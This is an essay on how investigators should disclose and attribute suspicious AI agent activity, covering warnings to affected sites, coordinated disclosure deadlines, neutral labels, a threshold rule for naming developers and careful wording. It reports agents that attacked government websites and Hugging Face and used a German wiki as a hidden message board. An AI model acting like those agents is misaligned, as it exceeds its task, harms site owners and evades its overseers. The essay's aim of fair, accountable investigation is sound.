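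Developers may respond to unwelcome publicity by making their agents harder to recognise. A developer that sees headlines quoting labels like the OpenAI names on the German wiki has a reason to tell its agents not to use them. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this. Wijk and colleagues had a related concern, that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in after an incident. They acknowledged that this concern had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

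Removing labels would hurt developers too. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of OpenAI's server, which helped OpenAI confirm that the attack came from its own agents. By then, OpenAI was trying to shut them down. Investigators can strengthen the incentive to keep labels by crediting companies that label their traffic clearly, and by using the label to contact a company before naming it in a headline.

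## Who should be told before publication?

When the German wiki report came out, OpenAI complained that it could not respond meaningfully because it had not had a chance to review the findings. Neither Xinhua nor Nolan says why the researchers did not show the report to the company. The closest thing to a reason is a comment by Thomas Larsen, one of the four researchers, who told Axios afterwards that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. The researchers believed OpenAI had known about the agents since June, so they may have felt no duty to warn the company.

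If the four outside researchers had asked OpenAI first, the company might well have ignored them. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, later said the company had refused to answer their questions.

OpenAI's complaint is weak on the main point, whose agents they were, because OpenAI confirmed a day later that they were its own. The complaint is stronger on the details, because the researchers did not know whether the agents were being trained or tested. They also wrote on collusion.wiki that the agents' recorded reasoning, which only OpenAI holds, would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives. If the researchers had sent OpenAI these questions a few days before publication, they could have published either its answers or its refusal to answer.

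They could have done this without showing OpenAI the report, because a company can tell whether agents are its own from a list of dates, user names and sample posts. Reading the whole draft would let the company correct other mistakes, but it would also give it time to publish its own version first.

### What other investigators did

Cable and colleagues published their report five days after telling the US Department of Education about the attempted hack on 25 September. But a New York Times story, also dated 25 September, is their report's source for the department's response that it had seen no impact on its services. So the department seems to have had only hours before the attempt was in the news.

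Canada had two days' warning before publication. The Straits Times' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* and Nichols both report that Transluce alerted the Canadian authorities, but neither mentions any notice to OpenAI.

The Straits Times story, from Reuters, also shows why a site needs the records themselves. It dates the first attempts to 8 May, but Cable and colleagues date them to 28 May. An administrator relying on the story would have searched the wrong day's logs.

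The Swarmchasers sent questions to Tencent about the agents on Amap. NDTV reported that the company gave no official answer, but that sources close to it told the researchers the agents ran on third-party models. Tencent later gave the same explanation publicly. Asking may therefore have produced a useful correction, since the researchers' preliminary report had said the fleet was probably from Hunyuan. But people close to Tencent may share its interest in clearing Hunyuan, and an anonymous source can mislead an investigator, as Krebs found in the Ubiquiti case.

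The Swarmchasers published that preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still active. Tencent answered publicly 12 days later. The fleet's known activity lasted 11 days, so if the researchers had waited for an official answer, they might not have published until it was over.

Security companies that track human intruders usually concentrate on warning the victims. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, begins with a note on disclosure. After finding victims' source code and the intruders' logs in an openly accessible directory, the investigators told the affected organisations and national computer emergency response teams on 6 July and waited seven days before publishing. Nobody would expect them to ask the intruders for comment, but an AI developer is a different kind of suspect because it may have had nothing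 to do with the activity and may have the logs to show it.

### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Researchers who find software flaws have a well-established procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software), with enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a patch. The researcher also sets a deadline and normally publishes when it passes, even if there is no patch. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep the flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

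If the vendor releases a patch in time, the researcher usually waits to publish the technical details so that users can install the patch first. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls its version "90+30". The vendor has 90 days to produce a patch, and the security firm publishes details 30 days after the patch.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out similar terms for flaws its models find in other people's software. A vendor that is making progress can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within seven days. If the vendor hasn't replied within 30 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator.

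These periods are about to get shorter. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will also cut its deadline in two steps.

| Who reports the flaw | Time before publication | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | Outside coordinator after 30 days without a reply; details 45 days after a patch |
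| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply; details 30 days after a patch |
| Project Zero | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | Same deadline whatever the severity |
| Trail of Bits | 90 days | Details 30 days after a patch |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | Normally publishes only with the vendor's consent |

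Anthropic explained that the old deadlines assumed vendors fixed flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. AI has undermined both assumptions. The second assumption is just as doubtful for agent activity in public records. Volunteers were finding more of the wiki agents' sites within hours of the first report, so if an investigator keeps such a discovery secret for three months, someone else will probably publish it first.

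OpenAI announced its disclosure policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). The current version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), keeps first reports private but allows OpenAI to publish without the vendor's consent in some cases, such as when there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw, the vendor is unlikely to act appropriately, or the public interest needs protecting. OpenAI may also publish if notifying the vendor would be futile.

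The wiki researchers could have used some of these reasons against OpenAI, which by their account had known about the agents since June and had told nobody outside the company. But under the same policy OpenAI would normally contact a vendor first, and the researchers could have contacted OpenAI first too, with a deadline of a few days.

### Where the procedure doesn't fit

Investigators can report a software flaw to whoever maintains the software, but unattributed agent activity often has no known operator or developer. dxw's *Responsible disclosure policy* is to publish a flaw immediately if the software's maker can't be reached. If investigators applied that rule to agents, they would publish almost every unattributed case immediately, even though they could easily have found and warned the affected site.

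Confirmation is also harder than for a software flaw, which a researcher can demonstrate by triggering it again, whatever the vendor says. An outsider can't rerun an agent whose model, instructions and harness are unknown, so the best confirmation has to come from a company with an interest in the answer. That is a reason to ask the company, but not a reason to hold back publication if it doesn't reply.

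The activity may also still be going on. On 23 September Cable and colleagues published records that ran to 16 September and warned that agents might still be using the same services. The seven-day limit for flaws under attack is a better model for such a case than the usual 90 days. If Transluce had given Canada 90 days from 28 September, the report would not have appeared until 27 December.

Secrecy also keeps attackers from learning about a software flaw before users can protect themselves. If an agent's request has exposed a real flaw in a website, the investigator should withhold the technical details until the site's owner has fixed it. But the attempts on the Canadian archive apparently failed, so if Transluce had kept them secret for months, the secrecy would mainly have protected the reputation of whichever company was responsible.

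FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it may withhold findings to prevent clear safety harms, such as those from disclosing an unpatched flaw, but not to protect a particular company from competitive harm. An investigator of agent activity could adopt the same rule with little change.

Finding the right contact can be difficult even when the developer is known. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers systems that Anthropic owns, operates or controls, which would not include a public archive that a Claude agent had attacked. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* excludes model safety but gives a separate contact for incidents involving the lab's model, Inkling. An investigator who uses the ordinary security form may get an automatic reply that the report is out of scope.

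Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that companies provide a dedicated channel, not just an email address, where outsiders can report flaws anonymously and stay in touch with the company while it works on them. It also recommends that companies protect evaluators who follow the rules from liability. Both measures would help volunteers who can't afford a lawyer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes OpenAI's promise of a framework for reporting its own misaligned models, but that promise doesn't by itself give outsiders anywhere to send what they find.

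An investigator who asks a developer about an agent through an existing reporting channel may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and could then lose the right to publish evidence that was already public. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that most existing channels for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and that developers grade the reports themselves.

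AI Frontiers proposes a third-party clearinghouse that would assess reports and pass them to the affected companies. The idea suits unattributed agents even better than jailbreaks, because a clearinghouse could send the same request to every major developer without suggesting that any of them is responsible. It would also know which developers had not replied.

### What each recipient can check

The affected site can confirm that the requests arrived and often whether they succeeded. It also has the most to lose from a delay, because it may need to repair something and its logs may be disappearing. Transluce told the Canadian government 111 days after the 9 June requests. If the archive's servers had deleted their logs after 90 days, a common limit, the records would have been gone three weeks before anyone knew to save them. An investigator should therefore warn the site as soon as the activity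 looks genuine, without waiting to settle the attribution.

If the agents used a relay, as they did in the Canadian case, the investigator should also ask the people who run it to preserve their logs. The investigator can do this in one email without accusing anyone. The investigator should copy the public records before writing to anyone. On the German wiki, whose software didn't keep the shortest edits, the researchers could no longer recover a few deleted pages when they rebuilt the rest.

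A cloud host can see which customer rented an address. It will rarely tell a stranger who the customer is, but it can preserve the customer's records and suspend the account. Both steps are quick when the host is not involved in the activity. In the Amap case, Tencent was both the host and the operator, so a message to its cloud business could have alerted the team running the agents.

Governments can check their own websites and warn other agencies. They can also ask a developer questions that are awkward to ignore, although they usually can't identify a model from a log any better than investigators outside government can. But an investigator who tells a government loses control of the timing. The Canadian cyber centre issued its statement the day before Transluce published. That did no harm, since the centre named no company, but another government might announce a suspected developer's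 name while the investigator was still waiting for an answer.

Officials won't necessarily hear about an incident from the developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. Until such rules exist, an agency may first learn of an incident from an investigator's private warning.

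The suspected developer can answer the most questions, because it can search its own records for the exact requests. Waiting a week for its reply would have been long enough in two of three cases. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack three days after it first contacted Hugging Face, and confirmed the wiki case a day after the report, while Tencent took 12 days from the first public report. The evidence in all three cases was unusually good, and a company given only a vague list of suspicious websites will need longer.

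A good message makes the search easier by giving exact times, network addresses, unusual strings and a few complete requests. Under Anthropic's policy for software flaws, a person reviews each report before Anthropic sends it, and Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports. Investigators could copy both habits. Swarm-hunters who use their own AI agents to look for suspicious traffic could easily send OpenAI hundreds of unchecked leads.

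A developer that is told before publication might delete records or invent an innocent explanation, and an outsider could not easily detect either. But saying nothing is also risky, because many companies delete logs automatically. A dated message asking the company to preserve particular records makes any later deletion much harder to excuse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a developer would destroy the records after a warning and a 30% chance that routine deletion would remove them during a month of silence. If a warning would stop the routine deletion, the records are much safer with the warning. Warning the company is riskier if the investigator has good reason to think that it is already hiding something. In that case, the investigator can first ask an affected government to request the records.

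### A reply without a veto

Journalists generally ask the subject of an accusation for comment before they publish it. This right of reply lets the subject deny, correct or explain the accusation, but not approve the article. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, for example, rules out giving funders any right to review or influence its content. If OpenAI meant in its complaint about the wiki report that it needed the finished text before it could answer, it confused a right to reply with a right to approve the article.

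Reporters don't have to hold a story because its subject hasn't answered their questions. In a case unrelated to AI, the Canadian outlet Ricochet sent questions to a government department about its dealings with a private intelligence firm. Over nine days, department staff exchanged more than a dozen emails with the reporters and kept promising answers, but would not say when. Ricochet published the story and described the exchange, so readers could see that the department had been given a fair chance to respond.

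The technology site TNW handled this less well in an article on when OpenAI had learned about the wiki agents. TNW noted that OpenAI had not publicly said whether it drew on the wiki case when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, then disclosed that TNW had not asked the company. The disclosure was honest, but asking would have been more useful, since readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have answered.

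Investigators sometimes have to give a developer more than a chance to reply. METR's team needed OpenAI's private records to study the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could redact the result. Wijk and colleagues rightly put a statement about the redactions on the first page. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have a reason to stay on good terms with a company because it decides whether they get access. Investigators who use only public web archives don't need that access and have no reason to offer the developer a veto.

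They may have other ties. Transluce publishes a responsible disclosure policy and an independence policy. In an appeal for donations, the lab says developers have used its systems to align models such as Claude 4. Claude's developer, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, the company that Transluce's incident reports most often implicate. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings, and a lab that builds tools for studying models will have developers among its users. But OpenAI could fairly ask whether Transluce would treat Anthropic the same way. FAR.AI caps income from commercial AI developers at 10% of its revenue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

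A short record of the notices would help readers judge how fairly an investigator has treated each company. It could read: "We sent the requests to the archive on Monday and to five developers on Tuesday. Two found no match in the records they searched, one is still looking, and two have not replied." The investigator should specify which records the companies searched, because a developer that checked only its public chatbot could have missed an internal test. The investigator also shouldn't count a missing reply as evidence against anyone. If a developer finds a match a month later, the investigator can add the answer and its date to the report.

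## When should a possible developer be named, and in what words?

After warning the affected site and asking developers to check their records, an investigator still has to decide what to publish about who was responsible. The options range from publishing nothing to stating as fact that a particular company did it. In between, the investigator can publish the activity without a name, give its unknown source a label, point out a resemblance to a company's earlier agents, or attribute the activity to the company with a stated level of confidence.

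### From silence to a flat statement

The best reason to publish nothing is that publication would do damage now, for instance by exposing an unrepaired flaw. Governments also keep quiet so they can go on watching an intruder. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) point out that intruders who learn they are being watched may change their methods or stop. But Egloff and Smeets add that a government needs a more active public strategy if it can't control the information, because others often track the same intruder. Investigators of AI agents have hardly any control, since volunteers are searching the same public archives, so they can probably keep a finding quiet for a few weeks at most.

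Publishing the records without naming a developer gives other sites and investigators most of what they need. But readers then can't tell whether the investigator has no lead or is withholding a good one.

A cluster label makes unexplained activity easier to discuss. Security companies have long used temporary labels for intruders they can't identify. Mandiant gives each group a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized", and Microsoft uses Storm and a number. In December 2020 FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, revealed that somebody had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. FireEye called the intruder UNC2452 and published ways to detect the malware, so companies could search their systems without knowing which country was responsible. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29, a group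 it already associated with Russia, a year later.

An investigator could similarly label the Canadian requests of 28 May "LAC-1" and those of 9 June "LAC-2". Separate labels avoid the unproven assumption that one source sent both sets. If OpenAI later found one day's requests in its logs, the investigator could add the company's name to that day's label and leave the other unattributed.

Labels can also cause confusion. Egloff and Smeets mention that the hackers of France's foreign intelligence service are known as both SnowGlobe and Animal Farm, and volunteers who each invent their own labels would soon have several for the same activity. The label also has to be neutral, because "OAI-like-3" would still name OpenAI.

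Pointing out a resemblance gives other investigators a lead to test and shows them where the suspicion comes from. But it leaves the named developer under suspicion, while the investigator takes almost no risk of being proved wrong. If OpenAI proved that another company had sent the Canadian requests, Transluce's sentence about similar tactics would still be true.

Stating a probability with an attribution is riskier for the investigator because it makes the claim easier to test, and this is a reason to do it. "We think there is a 70% chance that an OpenAI model sent these requests" gives the company a specific claim to dispute. Over many cases, readers could also check whether an investigator's 70% claims are true about 70% of the time. The drawback is that the number may be a guess, and readers may mistake it for a measurement.

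Naming the developer without a hedge is right when no reasonable doubt remains, because a hedge would mislead readers. When Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's agents using the German wiki as a private message board, OpenAI had confirmed the link two days earlier. Writing "suspected OpenAI agents" would have suggested that the company was still disputing the link.

A report should specify what the company did, even when it names the company without hedging. "Tencent's agents" is a fair description of the Amap fleet if it means that Tencent ran them, but it could also suggest that Tencent trained the model, which Tencent denies. "Tencent ran the agents" avoids this ambiguity. Egloff and Smeets reproduce the researcher Jason Healey's ten-degree scale of state responsibility for cyber operations, which ranges from operations that a government conducts itself to those that it prohibits and helps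 to stop. A developer's responsibility varies in much the same way. OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Another developer might know that a customer's agent was attacking websites and ignore it, or try to stop the customer and fail. "Linked to" could describe all of these, so a more specific verb is better.

### Is it ever right to name a company in doubt?

Some people will think investigators should never publish a company's name unless they are confident in the attribution. The best argument for this is that publishing a doubtful name achieves little that a private message to the company can't, while the suspicion it creates is hard to undo. A fixed rule also protects investigators from their own excitement. After a week of studying logs, an investigator who knows that a famous name will get the report noticed can easily find reasons to make an exception.

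But "confident" has no obvious definition. If investigators can name a developer only by claiming confidence, they have a reason to claim it, so the rule could encourage the overstatement it is meant to prevent. The rule also doesn't work when the name is already in the data, as it was with the "oai" tags in the Education Department requests.

The opposite view is that leaving out an obvious suspect misleads readers. By the end of September 2026, many people who read about unidentified agents on a government website would have thought of OpenAI anyway. If an investigator had examined that possibility and not reported it, those readers would have had to guess without the evidence for and against it. Transluce at least told readers that it had considered OpenAI and was not confident.

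This is a good argument for addressing a suspicion readers already have, but a poor one for creating a new suspicion. The obvious suspect can also be the wrong one, as Anthropic probably was in the Amap case.

An investigator can sometimes satisfy both sides by describing the comparison without naming a suspect: "We compared these requests with confirmed activity from two companies' agents and found no match strong enough for an attribution." Readers then know the investigator checked the known cases. But if one company was a much closer match than the other, this wording hides that, and the investigator has to decide whether to report it.

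### A rule for deciding

A short calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the probability that the link to the company is true. Suppose that naming the company does good worth B if the link is true and harm worth H if it is false. Naming is then worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which gives this rule:

**name the company if p > H / (H + B)**

If a wrong name does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for naming a developer is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. An investigator who is 70% sure should leave the name out, even though the company is probably responsible.

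The threshold should be based only on the benefit that naming adds. Suppose private notice already provides 60% of the benefit, because the developer searches its logs and the affected site protects itself. Naming then adds 0.4B, and the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 0.4), or about 88%. The table gives the thresholds for other values.

| Harm of a wrong name compared with the full benefit of a right one | Threshold without private notice | Threshold if notice secures 60% of the benefit |
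|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% | 56% |
| Equal | 50% | 71% |
| Three times as large | 75% | 88% |
| Ten times as large | 91% | 96% |

The illustrative 57% chance that an OpenAI model sent the Canadian requests is far below the threshold if a wrong name would do three times as much harm as a correct one would do good. If a wrong name would do only half as much harm as a correct one would do good, 57% is just enough, even after notice. That ratio isn't absurd for OpenAI, because a false story about 13 failed requests would add little to what people already believed about it. For an unknown start-up, the bottom row may be more realistic.

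A hedge lowers the threshold only if it reduces the harm of a wrong name by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of a right one. In the case with the 88% threshold, a hedge that halved the harm and preserved 90% of the remaining benefit would lower the threshold to 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.36), or about 81%. If readers ignore the hedge, as the experiments on headlines suggest many would, the harm stays the same while the benefit still falls, and the threshold rises to 89%. Adding "we have not confirmed this" therefore doesn't justify printing a name on weak evidence.

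The rule has other gaps. It treats p as known, but p will be too high if investigators mostly have one company's confirmed activity for comparison. It lets a benefit to the public outweigh harm to an innocent company, which many people would consider unfair. It also leaves out some effects of naming. A wrongly named company may issue a denial that helps investigators find the real source, and an operator may respond to a correct name by removing its labels.

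The rule also considers only naming the company now or never naming it, but an investigator can usually wait. If OpenAI might answer within a week, a short delay does little harm and could move p close to 0% or 100%. An investigator can add a name later much more easily than remove one that newspapers have already printed.

Finally, judging each case separately can hide the importance of a series. Egloff and Smeets observe that cyber operations that each look too minor to attribute may together have serious effects. Thirteen failed requests to an archive are trivial, but they would matter more if the same developer's agents had tried the same thing on 50 other websites.

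An investigator can't estimate B without deciding what naming the developer is supposed to achieve. Egloff and Smeets list several goals for governments, including setting standards of behaviour, deterring intruders, disrupting their work and helping others defend themselves. These goals can lead to different decisions. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which concluded that public disclosures had failed to deter the groups but may have disrupted them, because the groups paused their operations. They conclude that more public attribution is not always better.

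### Likelihood and confidence are different things

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets a common standard for how US intelligence agencies express doubt. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives each term for likelihood a range of probabilities.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
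| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The UN's climate panel defines "likely" as above 66%, so an investigator who uses the word needs to print the range beside it. Even then, the range may be too wide for deciding whether to name a developer, because if the threshold for naming is 75%, "likely" covers estimates both above and below it.

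The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which is how well supported a judgment is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who has never seen the coin may also say 50%, but a few tosses could change that estimate a lot. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

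Transluce's phrase "do not confidently attribute" makes it easy to confuse how likely it is that an OpenAI model sent the requests with how good the evidence for that estimate is. To follow the directive, the lab would need to address each in a separate sentence.

The directive doesn't define the confidence levels. According to the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently as a result. Investigators should therefore give the reason as well as the level: "Our confidence is low because we have records from only one developer's agents."

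Analysts also have to assess other plausible explanations and, where appropriate, identify evidence that would change their minds. The strongest rival explanation for the Canadian requests is probably that another developer's agent made them while doing a similar task. That would be less plausible if any of the 899 requests contained a label specific to OpenAI's systems, and more plausible if several developers' agents were found to turn to the same archive when they get stuck. Investigators who publish a list of such evidence before they know the results will find it harder to explain away a result that contradicts their view.

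The directive tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", which supports the case for investigators naming the obvious suspect. But intelligence analysts write mainly for officials, who can ask about a judgment before acting on it. Anyone can read an investigator's web report, and most people will hear about it second-hand.

### Confidence without evidence

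A stated level of confidence can't replace evidence that readers can check, as Anthropic's best-known attribution shows. In November 2025 the company reported that hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases, and that the model had done most of the work. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

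Anthropic was well placed to know which model the hackers had used, because it could see their activity in its own records. It also linked the operator to the Chinese state, but its public report gave outsiders almost no way to test that claim. Security researchers complained that the report left out the network addresses, malware samples and other traces that such reports usually include. Some suspected the report was marketing, since Anthropic also argued in it that defenders need models like Claude.

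These criticisms don't show that Anthropic was wrong. It had contacted affected organisations and the authorities, who may have seen more evidence than the public did. Publishing everything could have exposed victims or shown the hackers how Anthropic had found them. But the public had to trust Anthropic's description of the hackers as Chinese. Anthropic could have reduced the need for trust by letting an outside team inspect the evidence, as OpenAI later did with METR after the Hugging Face attack.

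The Dutch government gave the public much more to examine in 2018, when it accused Russian military intelligence of trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Egloff and Smeets write that officials displayed copies of four Russian officers' passports, photographs of their equipment, and a receipt for a taxi from the service's barracks to a Moscow airport. Russia rejected the accusation, but people could judge the evidence for themselves. The Dutch had the unusual advantage of having caught the men in a car near the organisation's headquarters, so showing the evidence gave away few secrets.

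Public attributions by states and security companies are often neither transparent nor verifiable, according to the University of Oxford's summary of an article by Egloff. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* argues that states should reasonably explain and justify their attributions, but accepts that they will withhold some information. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* compares 164 official attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, and finds that states have no clear shared understanding of how to make them responsibly.

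Investigators who use public archives have less excuse for secrecy than a spy agency or an AI company. Cable and colleagues released a downloadable copy of the Education Department requests, so a sceptic can count the "oai" tags without relying on their count. An investigator who must keep a clue private, perhaps to protect a source or prevent copying, should disclose that it exists and give the probability with and without it.

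### "Alleged" developers

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has fields for an "alleged developer" and an "alleged deployer". The deployer is roughly what an investigator of agents would call the operator. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors not to infer that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google developed a system from its visual style or from how widespread a company's products are. If the source doesn't establish who the developer was, editors should use a general description such as "large language model developers" or leave the specific name out.

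An editor following this rule would have no basis for listing OpenAI as the alleged developer in the Canadian case, because Transluce declined to make that attribution. The case might not even qualify as an incident, since the guide warns against treating every blocked probe as near harm.

The convention usefully separates the developer from the deployer. But if every developer is called "alleged", readers can't tell a company that has admitted responsibility from one that an investigator only suspects. Atherton and McGregor partly solve this by how they word the titles. Editors should state directly what a company has admitted, and use "reportedly" or "allegedly" for claims still in dispute.

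That distinction is lost when someone counts the entries. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reported that OpenAI accounted for 14% and Meta for 10% of the incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers. Those percentages don't show how many of the links were confirmed. The tracker noted that the developers in almost half of all reported incidents were unknown. Atherton and McGregor caution that a high count for a company doesn't necessarily measure its culpability. A separate field marked "confirmed", "attributed" or "resembles" would let researchers exclude the doubtful cases before counting.

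### The Canadian finding at three strengths

An investigator could write up the Canadian requests without naming a developer:

> Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. Thirteen carried attack payloads, which apparently failed. We think AI agents sent the requests, because the requests combined a search for obscure divorce records with attempts to find security holes. We do not know which model produced them or who was running it, and the requests on the two days may have come from different sources.

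In this version, the author asserts the numbers, the dates and the judgment that agents were involved. If the requests turned out to come from a genealogist with a script, the author would have been wrong about the agents, but no AI company would have been harmed by the mistake.

A stronger version adds the resemblance:

> The requests resemble other activity from the same weeks, which we have attributed to OpenAI. In both cases, the agents used Arquivo.pt, collected obscure data aggressively and probed for security holes. We have not measured how often other developers' agents do the same, and we do not attribute these requests to any company.

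The author now has to show that each similarity is real and defend the earlier attributions to OpenAI, because the comparison depends on them being correct. The author also implies that the similarities help identify the developer. An investigator who believes that most developers' agents would have behaved the same way should therefore leave the comparison out, because it would be true but misleading.

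The third version makes an attribution:

> We think an OpenAI model likely (55–80%) produced the requests. We have low confidence in this estimate because it relies mostly on shared tactics and we have few records of other developers' agents. We do not know whether OpenAI or one of its customers was running the model.

To defend this, the author has to explain where the range comes from and why an OpenAI model is more likely than all other explanations combined. The published evidence could support either of the first two versions but not this one, because nobody has measured how common the tactics are. The stronger of those two is easier to justify for OpenAI, which many readers already suspected, than for a company nobody had connected with such activity.

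The disclaimer in the resemblance version, "We do not attribute these requests to any company", is also blunter than Transluce's own and has no adverb for a translator to strengthen or weaken. Transluce's disclaimer was not always translated faithfully. The TVN24 report *Kolejny incydent. AI poza kontrolą* quotes the lab as unable to attribute the attempts to OpenAI "with complete certainty", under a subheading that puts OpenAI among the suspects. A Polish reader could easily conclude that Transluce was almost certain. TRT Haber, relaying The Washington Post, kept the disclaimer but described the earlier agents as confirmed to be OpenAI's, whereas Transluce had written only that it had attributed their activity to the company.

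### Headlines

A headline should make only claims that the investigator would defend without the text below it. If a company appears in the report only because of a resemblance, its name should stay out of the headline, as well as the summary line and preview image that appear when people share the link. Cable and colleagues kept OpenAI's name out of all three.

An investigator can help journalists write a careful headline by offering a short summary that is accurate by itself, such as "AI agents of unknown origin tried and failed to hack Canada's national archive." Atherton and McGregor recommend titles that editors won't have to replace each time new facts emerge. A headline that doesn't name a developer meets that standard because it stays correct whether OpenAI later confirms the link, denies it or never replies.

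If the evidence justifies naming a company in the headline, the headline should also state the company's role. "OpenAI model" and "OpenAI test" take no more space than "OpenAI agents", and readers are less likely to misunderstand them.

### The investigator's interests

Egloff and Smeets note that a well-publicised attribution can improve an agency's reputation and help it justify its budget. Investigators of AI agents have similar incentives. A nonprofit may need donations, a forensics start-up needs customers, and a volunteer may want credit for finding something first. Naming a famous developer makes all three easier to get. Readers should know about these incentives, even though they don't make an attribution false, so the report should disclose any funding from or business with the named company and its competitors.

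Disclosing a bias doesn't remove it. A better safeguard is to give a colleague the new requests along with records from several developers' agents, with the companies' names removed, and ask which set the requests most resemble, if any. If the colleague can't pick out the suspected developer, the investigator shouldn't name it on the basis of a resemblance. If no colleague is available, investigators can at least ask themselves whether they would publish the same evidence against a company they admire or depend on.

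### Corrections

Anthropic corrected its report on the Chinese group a day after publication. The company had originally written that the hackers' use of Claude produced thousands of requests per second, and it changed this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. It added a dated note quoting both versions.

An investigator who revises or withdraws an attribution should correct it everywhere the original claim appeared. If the investigator removes a company's name from the text but leaves it in the title, the summary line or the name of a data file, people will keep finding the accusation. The investigator should also write to the news outlets and databases that repeated it. The directive for US intelligence agencies requires analysts to explain how a new judgment differs from their earlier ones, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise or reclassify an entry when later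 reporting undermines it.

A correction should specify which claim has changed. If OpenAI found that a customer had used one of its models to send the Canadian requests, an investigator who had attributed them to "an OpenAI model" would only need to add the customer's role, but one who had written "OpenAI hacked the archive" would have to retract the accusation. If OpenAI instead reported finding no match, the investigator should publish the denial and lower the estimated likelihood that an OpenAI model was involved.
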